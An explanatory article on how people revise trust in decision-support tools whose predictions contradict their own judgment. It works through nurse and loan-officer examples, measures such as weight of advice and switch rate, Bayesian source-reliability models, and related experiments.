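# Why people distrust model predictions that contradict their own judgment, and what this means for decision-support tools

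## What does it mean for a prediction to lose credibility?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such tools to flag patients who are getting worse, and banks use them to screen loan applications. The person deciding usually has a view of the case already, and sometimes the tool's output contradicts it. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers have studied how far the person's opinion of the tool drops when this happens, and whether the person follows the tool anyway.

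A nurse on a hospital ward has just seen a patient and thinks he has a 20% chance of deteriorating in the next day. The tool on her screen predicts that he will deteriorate. Her 20% estimate is her initial judgment, meaning what a user thinks before seeing the model's output. She now has to decide how to respond to the mismatch.

When a tool warns about a patient who seems fine to the nurse, she can doubt the tool, which has perhaps reacted to a blood pressure that is always low in this patient. She can also doubt herself, since she has six other patients and saw this one for two minutes. She can go back to the bedside and look again, or she can notify the doctor, as the hospital's protocol requires, and still believe that the patient is fine.

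*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of all these, drawn from interviews with 15 nurses and doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane. Both hospitals use a score that converts vital signs into a number from 0 to 8 or more. Above a threshold, the nurse must examine the patient and, if the number is high enough, tell the doctor. One junior doctor described night-time calls about a patient whose blood pressure is normally 95 and had fallen to 89, below the alert line of 90. The nurse making that call probably follows the rule without believing the alert. A nurse educator wanted staff to investigate when the monitor did not match what they saw, instead of just calling the emergency team. Another junior doctor said that a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could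 lead an undecided clinician to order tests.

The absence of an alert is also a prediction, and it can contradict a nurse's judgment. Several nurses had watched colleagues suspect that a patient was getting worse but do nothing because the score had not crossed the threshold. Nurses can also get around a score unofficially by changing the inputs. *Critical Points of Risk*, a paper on Britain's National Early Warning Score, cites research in which experienced nurses altered scores to fit their own judgment or left out vital signs they thought unnecessary.

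A person can doubt a tool without doubting their own judgment, and vice versa. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) traces many of the wrong diagnoses that physicians made with an AI system to a failure to monitor their own reasoning or a failure to monitor the system.

### Credibility, trust and reliance

A model's credibility is how accurate and competent the user believes it to be. If a nurse believes a tool is less accurate or competent after reading its prediction, the tool has lost credibility with her, whether or not it deserved to.

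Tonight she can lower her trust in the tool because its claim sounds wrong to her. This is expectation-based updating, which means revising one's view of a source by how plausible its claims seem. Tomorrow, when she knows what happened to the patient, she can revise her view again based on whether the claim turned out to be true, which is outcome-based updating. Under some conditions, Bayesian probability theory allows people to trust a source less before they know the outcome, although this may look like prejudice.

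Stated trust is what users report when a researcher asks them. Much of the field, including *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you are vulnerable. This is broader than credibility, because the nurse could think the tool is accurate and still not trust it, for example because she would be blamed for its mistakes.

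Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the user's final decision follows the model, whatever the user says about trusting it. A final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is an override. A user who overrides a prediction can still believe it. For example, a nurse may accept that a patient will get worse and still not call the emergency team, because the patient has asked for comfort care only. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also distinguish trust, which is a perception, from reliance, which an observer can see. They note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

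In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, 59 of them registered nurses, each reviewed 21 short fictional cases. Each case came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and the researchers had made 11 of the 21 wrong on purpose. The clinicians accepted or rejected each one and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. They rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on average than the correct ones, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748).

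Clinicians accepted wrong advice less often than correct advice, which they took about 84% of the time, so trust and behaviour were related. But a lower trust rating clearly did not guarantee rejection, even though the trust score included a question about how likely the clinician was to act on the advice. The researchers did not record what the clinicians thought before they saw the AI's answer, so we cannot tell how many acceptances were changes of mind. The figures are also group averages, which do not show that the same person distrusted a recommendation and then took it. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections; without those, the share of wrong advice accepted rises slightly, to 52%.

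In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more, with a correlation of 0.425. Differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. This matters for reading the medical literature, where researchers report a rise in trust more often than a change in behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 28 that reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, and 11 that documented a favourable change in what clinicians did.

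### Two measures of reliance

For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a hospital manager expects 100 admissions next week, a forecasting model predicts 160, and the manager settles on 118. The two forecasts differ by 60 and the manager moved 18 towards the model's, so the weight given to the model's advice is 18/60, or 0.30. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it outright.

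Whether a weight of 0.30 on the model's forecast is too low depends on how accurate the model is compared with the manager. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average the two forecasts, which gives the model a weight of 0.5. A manager who settled on 0.30 would then be showing egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else. With independent errors, 0.30 would be right only if the model's squared errors were on average more than twice as large as the manager's.

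When a decision is a choice between options, the usual measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the model's answer. (*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this name, while He and colleagues call it the switch fraction.) If a nurse and a tool disagree about 15 patients and she switches to the tool's answer on 3 of them, her switch rate is 20%.

The two measures can differ for the same event. Suppose the tool had put the chance of deterioration at 80% and the nurse had raised her estimate from 20% to 38%. Her weight of advice would be 0.30. But if she calls the doctor only when she thinks deterioration is more likely than not, she still would not call, and the switch rate would not capture the change in her estimate.

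Why not simply count how often the user's final answer matches the model's? Because most of that agreement may have been there from the start. Consider two nurses who each assess 100 patients:

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool from the start | 85 | 60 |
| Disagreed at first | 15 | 40 |
| Switched to the tool's answer | 3 | 28 |
| Final agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Switch rate | 20% | 70% |

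Nurse A and Nurse B have the same raw agreement with the tool, even though Nurse A gives its predictions little weight and Nurse B defers to them most of the time. Raw agreement is even more misleading on a ward than in the table, because most patients do not deteriorate. A nurse and a tool that both predict "stable" nearly every time will agree nearly every time without either influencing the other.

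Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, found this kind of coincidence. They asked 112 online workers to guess whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year, first alone and then with a model's prediction in view. In 29% of the trials that ended in agreement, participants rated their reliance on the model below 3 out of 7, having reached the same answer by themselves. Switching answers is a decent sign of reliance but a poor sign of trust. When participants switched, their reported reliance was 33% higher than when they kept their first answer, while their reported trust was only 5.5% higher.

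A switch rate also needs a baseline, because people who are unsure sometimes change their answer for no good reason. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with them again, and they switched to its answer 61% of the time. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

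That is another wide gap between trust and reliance, but some of the switching could be chance, because the researchers had picked for this last round a question on which each student felt least sure. They estimated chance switching as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so the estimate ranges from zero for a student who is certain to one half for a student with no confidence. Average confidence was about 0.21, which gives a baseline of roughly 40%. The chatbot's influence is the difference between that baseline and the observed switching rate of 61%, or about 21 percentage points.

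### Biases in both directions

Confirmation bias is the tendency to judge evidence as better when it supports what one already believes. The nurse shows it if she accepts a prediction of "stable" without question but looks for faults in a prediction of "deteriorating" that rests on the same data. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, a guide for health service staff, uses "confirmation bias" only for uncritically accepting output one agrees with, and "rejection bias" for dismissing a contradicting recommendation without due consideration.

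Algorithm aversion is preferring a human forecast to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. It is easily confused with a dislike of being contradicted. If a nurse dismisses a model's warning that contradicts her judgment, we can distinguish the two by asking whether she would have dismissed the same warning from an equally reliable colleague. If she would have, she isn't dismissing it because it came from a model.

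Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people follow an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. The guide links it to time pressure and to clinicians working outside their specialty. Another risk is false confirmation, in which a user becomes more confident in an error because the model makes the same one. For example, a nurse wrongly thinks a patient is safe, the tool predicts the same, and nobody checks on him until morning.

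Clinicians interviewed for the guide proposed, as a partial remedy, that staff record their own opinion before seeing the AI's prediction. Researchers also need the user's initial opinion to compute a switch rate. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision before seeing the advice.

### Three kinds of conflict

So far the nurse and the tool have disagreed about an outcome. She thinks the patient will probably be fine, and the tool predicts that he will not. A switch rate can capture only this kind of conflict.

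A tool's prediction can also match a clinician's but rest on different reasons. Suppose both predict that a patient will get worse. The clinician is worried because he has become confused since lunch, but the tool lists his blood pressure as the top factor, and she knows that reading is normal for him. She may think less of the tool even though its prediction matches hers.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated decisions from reasons in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Each of 121 participants saw replies from three chatbots. One matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the values behind it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the values. When asked which they would consult, 40% chose the chatbot that shared their values but recommended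 the opposite decision, making it the most popular choice. This was ten percentage points more than chose the chatbot that reached their favoured decision for reasons they did not hold. The result shows that people judge reasons separately from the decision, and often care about the reasons more. However, these dilemmas have no correct answer, and the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so the result may not carry over to settings such as a hospital ward, where the outcome soon shows who was right.

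The last kind of conflict is over what the tool was built to predict. The tool may estimate the chance of an emergency call in the next 24 hours, while the nurse wants to know whether a doctor's visit tonight would do any good. The tool and the nurse can both be right, and she can still find the prediction useless. Doctors in the Brisbane interviews made this kind of complaint. They said the score felt arbitrary and that they wanted the probability of a specific event they could respond to.

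### Why adoption depends on the conflicts

If a hospital's decision-support tool always agrees with its users, it may reassure them or reinforce their mistakes, but patients get the same care they would have received without it. The tool can improve decisions only in cases where it contradicts a user who then changes course, and those are also the cases where its predictions seem least believable.

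Some researchers therefore study disagreements directly. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians chose treatments for four patients with sepsis. The researchers picked moments when a model's recommendation differed substantially from what clinicians had historically done. Nobody could be certain whether the model or the clinicians were right, because the records do not show how a patient would have fared on a treatment they did not receive.

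When the right answer is known, a tool's effect on the number of correct decisions is the number of errors it corrects minus the number of correct judgments it leads people to abandon. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports both counts for a group of dermatologists. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist abandoned the correct answer in 82. The net gain was 57 correct diagnoses. Following the AI in every one of these cases would have produced a net gain of 815.

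## Is it reasonable to trust a source less because it surprised you?

Probability theory supports, up to a point, trusting a source less because it said something that seems wrong. Most people would think less of a stranger who told them that the Earth is flat, without feeling obliged to look into it first. The nurse does the same if she thinks less of the tool tonight because its warning sounds wrong. Her reasoning looks circular, though, because she is judging the tool by her own estimate of 20%, which nobody has checked, and the hospital installed the tool to correct estimates like hers.

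### A tool that is either right or random

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of the problem in 2003. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out its two main assumptions: a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable source makes the claim with a fixed probability, a, whether or not the claim is true. The person who hears the report does not know which kind of source it came from.

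Let h be the probability she gives the claim before the report, and let r be the probability she gives to the source being reliable. In the model, these are independent, so whether the tool works has no bearing on whether this patient is ill. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the patient is ill (h) and a 0.7 chance that the tool works (r), and that if it doesn't work, it goes off for half of all patients regardless of their condition (a = 0.5).

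Over 1,000 nights like this one, the tool would be reliable on 700. On those nights it would raise the alarm for the 140 patients who will deteriorate and stay silent for the other 560. On the remaining 300 nights it would raise 150 alarms at random, 30 for patients who will deteriorate and 120 for patients who will not.

| Nights with an alarm | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays well | Total |
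|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tool | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Random tool | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 170 | 120 | 290 |

Tonight the alarm has sounded, so tonight is one of the 290. The tool is reliable on 140 of them, or 48%, and the patient deteriorates on 170, or 59%. In general:

reliability after the report = rh / (rh + a(1 − r))

belief after the report = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (rh + a(1 − r))

The denominator in both is the probability of hearing the report at all.

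The nurse's trust in the tool has fallen from 0.70 to 0.48, and her estimate of the patient's risk has risen from 0.20 to 0.59. She can rationally trust the tool less and still raise her estimate considerably because of its report. In this model, the report always raises her belief in the claim, unless she was already certain about the claim or certain that the tool was random. Her lower trust in the tool therefore doesn't justify leaving her estimate at 0.20.

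This reasoning depends on her 20% estimate being accurate. If half of the patients she rates at 20% deteriorate, the alarm should not have surprised her, and she trusts the tool less because of her own error.

### Frequent alarms and rare ones

A little algebra shows that the tool loses credibility exactly when h is below a. What matters is whether she thinks the claim is less likely than an alarm from a random tool. An alarm that contradicts her can therefore raise her trust, if a useless tool would seldom have gone off. Here is the same nurse, with the same 20% estimate and the same initial trust of 0.70, facing tools with different values of a:

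| Chance that a random tool raises the alarm (a) | Trust after the alarm | Estimated risk after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Staff cannot observe *a* directly, because it describes how the tool would behave if it were worthless, but they can see how often the tool goes off. If it goes off for half the patients on a ward where few deteriorate, they have reason to suspect that it is random and that *a* is high.

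A developer could make alarms more believable by making them rare, but the tool would then lose credibility more easily when it stays silent, because silence lowers trust whenever h is above a. Suppose the nurse thinks another patient has a 60% chance of deteriorating and a tool with an a of 0.05 stays silent. Her trust in the tool should drop from 0.70 to 0.50, and her estimate of the risk from 0.60 to 0.30.

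Real tools are neither perfect nor random, but the model allows only those two possibilities. Taken literally, it implies that a single confirmed mistake proves a tool worthless. Merdes and colleagues defend it as a minimal picture of what someone can assume about an unfamiliar source, which is the best way to read it.

### Counting the same surprise twice

The nurse could easily make a mistake at this point. She finds the alarm implausible, so she lowers her trust in the tool, meaning the probability that it is reliable, from 0.70 to 0.48. She then uses 0.48 instead of 0.70 in the formula to judge the same alarm, which gives a risk of 0.42 instead of 0.59. If she calls the doctor only when deterioration is more likely than not, she doesn't call because of this mistake.

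The figure of 0.48 already includes her doubts about the claim, so she has counted its implausibility against the tool twice. The correct calculation starts with a 48% chance that the tool is reliable, in which case the patient will certainly deteriorate. There is also a 52% chance that the alarm is noise, in which case the probability of deterioration is still her original 20%. Together these give 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.2, which is about 0.59.

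Suppose another man who looks just as well sets off the same alarm before she has learned what happened to the first. She should now start from the lowered trust of 0.48, so 0.42 is the right answer for him. For a third such patient, she should end up at 0.30. A run of surprising alarms can therefore reduce a tool's influence before anyone knows whether it was right, even if its users reason correctly.

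In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng call this double counting "pre-screening." A pre-screener uses an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is, then uses the same statements to form a view of the subject. They suggest this is one reason people who disagree about climate science or medicine also tend to disagree about the experts. They also predict that first impressions of credibility have lasting effects and that too little trust is hard to undo.

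That could happen in the nurse's case if the alarm sounds again for the same patient. Suppose a random tool would decide each alarm independently. Two alarms in a row are then less likely from a random tool than from a reliable one with a sick patient. A nurse who weighs both alarms correctly should raise her trust from 0.48 back to 0.65. A nurse who double-counted the first alarm still thinks the patient will probably be fine, so the second alarm surprises her again, and she cuts her trust from 0.48 to 0.44.

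Avoiding the error completely is difficult. After the first alarm, the nurse's beliefs about the tool and the patient are no longer independent, because if the tool is reliable, the patient must be ill. Merdes and colleagues point out that someone who updates one report at a time and forgets this link will misjudge later reports, and the order of the reports will affect her conclusion. If the nurse handles the first alarm correctly but treats 0.59 and 0.48 as unrelated starting points for the second, she will put the risk at 0.80 instead of the correct 0.72. To get it right, she would have to remember every report and recalculate from the beginning each time, which is impractical on a night shift.

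### Taking a claim as evidence for the opposite

Bovens and Hartmann treat the least reliable source as uninformative. In the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, a source can also be wrong more often than right. Its reliability is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it reports correctly. At 0.5, its reports carry no information. Below 0.5, the source is anti-reliable, so a listener should take its claims as evidence for the opposite, as many people do when a used-car dealer recommends one car over another.

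The listener in Olsson's model does not know the reliability, so she spreads her belief over all the possible values and uses the average, M, to interpret a report:

belief after the report = Mh / (Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h))

She also gives more weight to low reliabilities when a claim seems unlikely to her, and to high ones when it seems likely. Simulations of the model often start with an average reliability of two thirds, or mild trust. With that starting point, the alarm on a patient with a 20% risk would raise the nurse's estimate of the risk to 33% and lower her average estimate of the tool's reliability from 0.67 to 0.58. So far, this resembles the other model.

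The difference appears after several surprising alarms. After three, for different patients whose outcomes she has not learned, the average reliability she assigns the tool is 0.43. A fourth alarm would then reassure her, lowering her estimate for the fourth patient from 20% to 16%.

This would be reasonable if the tool's output were reversed, and Merdes and colleagues mention measuring instruments with the ends of the scale swapped. But this is very unlikely in a hospital. A nurse has much better reason to suspect that a poor tool is noisy than that it is systematically inverted, so at worst she should ignore it.

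### How people respond to surprising claims

Olsson also worked on experiments testing whether people reason in either of these ways. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave online participants short claims that sounded either likely or unlikely. One likely claim was that drinking plenty of fluids is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the unlikely version recommended valium instead. The speaker was either credible (a clinical nurse specialist) or not (a drug addict).

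In one experiment, 131 people rated each speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, read what the speaker had said, and then rated the speaker again without being told whether the claims were true. Likely claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unlikely claims lowered them by 1.12 points (95% interval 0.80 to 1.43).

When the researchers repeated this with 79 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, likely claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51. Unlikely claims lowered them by only 0.20, and the interval ran from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so this result is inconclusive. The drop may have been small partly because the Mechanical Turk workers found the unlikely claims more convincing than the first group did. In the matching experiments on belief, they rated these claims 4.31 out of 10 for convincingness, compared with 2.96 in the first group. If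 those ratings work roughly like probabilities, the second group was hardly surprised, and the Bovens and Hartmann model with an a of 0.5 would predict only a slight loss of credibility.

A further experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read that a speaker had made a likely or an unlikely claim, then rated a neutral claim by the same speaker on another subject. For example, the nurse specialist who had recommended valium for coughs then praised a new heart medicine. People found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing after a likely claim than after an unlikely one. Most of the gap seems to come from the unlikely claims. Compared with people who saw only the neutral claim, those who first read an unlikely claim rated the neutral one 0.56 points lower, and those who first read a likely claim rated it 0.09 points higher. The researchers considered neither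 of these smaller differences conclusive.

This result fits the calculation about the next patient, which predicts that a speaker who makes one surprising statement will have somewhat less influence with the next. The effect is small on an 11-point scale, though, and it comes from a single remark by a fictional stranger.

Collins and colleagues also looked for anti-reliability. They asked 99 people how convincing each claim was, first on its own and then after learning who had made it. A credible speaker raised the rating by 1.84 points, and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.72. Among 79 Mechanical Turk workers, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73. The researchers read the drops as support for Olsson's model, since a source that was only uninformative should leave belief unchanged.

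A simpler explanation is that participants may give an unattributed claim some extra credibility because it appears in a university survey, and may stop doing so when they learn that it came from a drug addict. They would then be discounting the claim without believing its opposite. All the speakers in these experiments were people, and a separate body of research covers how users judge software that agrees or disagrees with them.

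### When your own judgment is the yardstick

Judging a tool by one report is crude. The nurse could instead compare its predictions with her own for hundreds of patients over several months, which seems much fairer. But *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how badly this comparison can mislead her if she never checks either set of predictions against the patients' actual outcomes.

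In the three economists' model of political news, a person wants to know about a series of issues, such as how well masks work or how much fraud took place in an election. She never learns the truth about any of them, but she has her own thoughts on each. She judges a news source by how closely its reports match her own reasoning, which she knows is noisy but is sure isn't slanted.

The model measures accuracy as correlation with the truth. Suppose her judgment has an accuracy of 0.2, so it is mostly noise. Even a perfect source would then correlate with her judgment at only 0.2. An unslanted source with an accuracy of 0.5 would correlate with it at 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. She knows her own accuracy is 0.2, so she divides 0.1 by 0.2 and correctly concludes that the source's accuracy is 0.5.

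Now suppose that she and the source lean the same way politically, and that this adds 0.1 to the correlation between them. She observes 0.2, divides by 0.2, and concludes that a mediocre source is perfect. She will prefer it to a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.9. If a source of the same quality leans the other way, the 0.1 comes off instead, and she concludes that it is worthless. The general formula is:

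perceived accuracy = true accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

Each bias here is a correlation with the partisan position on the issues. Dividing by her own accuracy magnifies a small bias. If her judgment had an accuracy of 0.8, the same 0.1 would raise her estimate of the source only from 0.5 to 0.625. Being modest about her judgment does not protect her, because the less accurate she knows it to be, the more she infers from a source's agreement with it.

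Gentzkow and colleagues then let people be unsure how good their own reasoning is, which can make them overconfident. Suppose shared bias raises the correlation between a person's reasoning and a source to 0.25. Unslanted reasoning with an accuracy of 0.2 could not correlate that strongly with any source, so she concludes that her own accuracy must be at least 0.25. This process never makes anyone underconfident.

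The weak point of the model is the assumption that people are certain of their own neutrality. The economists reply that someone with nothing to treat as unslanted could never work out whom to trust, and they show that the main results survive if people admit to a small bias. They also find that following a wide range of sources does not reliably fix the problem, and can make it worse. (Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had described a related mechanism in 2006, in a model where trust does not develop over time.)

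Clinicians could make the same mistake. If doctors at a hospital tend to take one group of patients' complaints too lightly, a model trained on their decisions may well underrate those complaints too. Those doctors would think the model was very accurate and would rate a model without this flaw lower. But unlike the news readers, they usually find out what happened to the patient.

### Plausibility or track record

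People often have to decide whether to trust a source without knowing if its claims are true. They then can't use outcome-based updating, even though it seems obviously better than judging a source by how plausible its claims sound. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) give the example of a witness who testifies to a jury once, about a one-off event. The jurors can assume some ordinary level of reliability for witnesses and stick to it, or revise it according to how believable the testimony is.

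Revising trust in a source after each report improved accuracy very little in simulations by Merdes and colleagues. In each simulation, an artificial agent with no initial opinion received ten reports on whether a claim was true. The researchers varied the source's accuracy from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, varied how often claims of this kind were true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Some agents revised their trust after each report, using Olsson's model or a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's. Others held their trust at 0.66 throughout. The final beliefs of the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both groups were less accurate than an ideal agent that knew the source's true accuracy, which a long and honest track record would provide.

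None of the agents that started without an opinion could detect a source that was consistently wrong. An agent that mildly trusts the source at first accepts its early false reports. Later false reports then match what the agent now believes, so the repetition increases its trust in the source.

Agents that knew how common the event really was judged their sources better, especially when the event was very common or very rare. But in those extreme cases, when the source was also highly accurate, agents using Olsson's model ended up with less accurate beliefs than agents that never revised their trust, because their expectations were so strong that they almost ignored the reports. This should worry anyone who builds tools for hospital wards, where deterioration is rare and even an excellent tool's warnings will usually sound implausible.

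Judging sources by plausibility can also polarise a group. Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30 to 90 agents that started neutral and were incapable of wishful thinking. They called a group polarised if at least one member became practically certain that the claim was true and another that it was false. When agents did not communicate, no group polarised if trust was fixed, but some did if agents revised their trust by plausibility. Communication made polarisation more common with either strategy.

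*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) reports simulations in which communicating agents that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first than agents whose trust stayed fixed. When the evidence was only 66% accurate, the fixed-trust agents later overtook them, because some of the revising groups had split into camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for their own side. Two nurses with different early experiences of the same tool could similarly grow further apart in how much they trust it, even if neither is careless.

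Track records can also mislead because they are short. A tool that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least two of its first five predictions wrong, and a nurse who has seen only those five could reasonably conclude that it is poor. This is why people who use a medical test normally judge its reliability from the much larger trials that the manufacturer had to run before selling it, rather than from their own patients. A nurse could use a tool's validation results in the same way, if the hospital showed them to her and the patients in them resembled hers.

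Von Sydow and colleagues note that outcome-based updating also assumes that people can know the outcome for certain. A warning can change the outcome it predicts. If the nurse calls the doctor, and the doctor gives fluids and antibiotics in time, the patient is well in the morning and the alarm looks false.

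## How do people judge a model whose accuracy they cannot check?

A loan officer turns down an applicant whom her decision-support tool had rated a good risk. She will never learn whether the tool was right, because the applicant got no loan to repay. If she had approved the loan, she might have waited years to find out. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) points out the same two problems in college admissions, where admitted students take years to show how well they do and nobody sees how the rejected ones would have done.

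Other outcomes become known but reveal little about whether the model was right. A failed job application has many possible causes, so an applicant who followed a chatbot's advice cannot easily tell whether the advice was at fault. Jones and colleagues add that some questions, such as those about history or personal relationships, never get a decisive answer. Developers can often measure a model's accuracy on past cases, but they do not always tell users the results.

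Users who cannot check a model's accuracy still have to decide how much to rely on it. Lu and Yin suspected that people base this decision on how often the model agrees with them when they feel sure, which they can always observe.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

In Lu and Yin's experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted the outcomes of real speed dates. For each case, they saw 22 facts about one person and their date, such as their ages and how attractive the person had found the date. The workers guessed whether the person wanted to meet the date again, saw a model's prediction, and gave a final answer. In the first experiment, the workers never learned whether any prediction was right.

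The experiment began with 20 cases on which people in a pilot study had felt sure and mostly given the same answer. The majority's answer was right in 14 of them. Lu and Yin randomly assigned each of 301 participants to one of three models, whose predictions they had set by hand to match the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20 cases. Each model was also right in 14 cases.

The model with 100% agreement therefore repeated all six of the majority's mistakes and could not have improved anyone's judgment. The model with 40% agreement was right in those six cases and wrong in six others. Whenever it agreed with the majority, the shared answer was correct, so its agreement was useful evidence.

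Participants then judged ten more cases that people tended to feel unsure about. The three models now made identical predictions, so any difference in reliance had to come from the earlier cases. The switch rate was about half a standard deviation higher among people who had seen 100% agreement than among people who had seen 40%. The pattern was similar for the model's correct and incorrect predictions. People who had seen 100% agreement also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

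Another of the experiments varied how sure its 402 participants felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. They again received no information about its accuracy. The model matched the majority's answer in 8 of 12 cases. When people felt sure in their agreements with the model, they relied on it less after confident disagreements than after unsure ones. Confidence in the disagreements had no detectable effect on reliance when people had mostly felt unsure in their agreements.

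Lu and Yin had not predicted this combination. Their explanation is that people who feel confident see a disagreement as an obvious mistake by the model, but people learn little about whether the model is correct when it agrees with them on hard cases. People who felt unsure also thought they were less accurate. How much people relied on the model roughly followed the difference between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate they thought they were. A novice who feels unsure most of the time may therefore not be alarmed when a model contradicts one of the few things she is sure of.

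This is the least certain of Lu and Yin's results. The groups turned out to differ in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin excluded the 94 people who had agreed with it in more than eight cases. Excluding people based on what they did during an experiment weakens the benefit of assigning them at random.

### Why agreement is convincing

In psychology, naive realism is the belief that one sees things as they are. People who hold this belief expect other reasonable people to see things the same way, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is uninformed, irrational or biased. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) studied this belief among 52 members of campus groups on both sides of the American abortion debate.

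Pro-choice and pro-life participants read about six women who had chosen abortions, rated their sympathy for each, and guessed how people on both sides would answer. The two sides' actual ratings were about 2 points apart, but pro-choice participants guessed a gap of 3.3 points and pro-life participants guessed 3.7. People on both sides thought that political ideology had influenced their own views less than their opponents' or even their allies' views.

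Naive realism can lead people to make too little use of good advice. *Naïve realism and capturing the “wisdom of dyads”* (Liberman, Minson and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 41 pairs of people estimated how others in their university's pool of research participants had answered political questions, such as whether to remove the words "under God" from the Pledge of Allegiance. Each person saw their partner's estimate and could then revise their own. They lost a dollar of their bonus for every percentage point of error.

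On average neither partner had better information, so the sensible weight of advice was about 0.5, but people gave their partner's estimate only about 0.29. They rated their own estimates as more objective than their partners', and the larger this difference, the less weight they gave the partner's estimate. When they had to rate the objectivity of both estimates before revising, they gave the partner's more weight. This suggests that perceived objectivity is part of the cause of the low weighting, although the exercise may also have made people think harder about the partner's estimate.

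Liberman and colleagues ran a second study with 130 Israeli business students. Seeing a partner's estimate reduced the students' average error from 18.4 to 16.8 percentage points, but averaging the two estimates would have reduced it to about 15.9.

These were disagreements between people. A loan officer is less likely to suspect software of having a political agenda, but she can still assume her own answer is correct and count the model's disagreement as an error.

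A disagreement matters more when a person feels sure of her own answer, which naive realism does not explain. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people without feedback on an adviser's accuracy use their own confidence instead, a strategy they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Suppose a question has two possible answers and you are 95% sure of yours. If an adviser gives the other answer, you should think there is a 95% chance that the adviser is wrong. If you are only 55% sure, you learn almost nothing about the adviser from the disagreement.

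### Independent errors

This heuristic can work well. Suppose the loan officer correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay in 70% of cases, and she is trying out two models, one with an accuracy of 80% and the other 60%. Suppose also that their errors have nothing to do with hers. She and a model agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a is her accuracy and b is the model's. She agrees with the better model 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, and with the worse one 54% of the time. Given enough cases, she can pick out the better model without ever seeing an outcome.

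Chance could easily hide a gap of 8 percentage points over a few dozen applicants. Now suppose she considers only the applicants she feels sure about, and that she is right about 90% of them. If the models are as accurate on these applicants as on the rest, the agreement rates are 74% and 58%, which doubles the gap to 16 points. For applicants where she is purely guessing, a is 0.5 and she will agree with any model half the time, however accurate it is.

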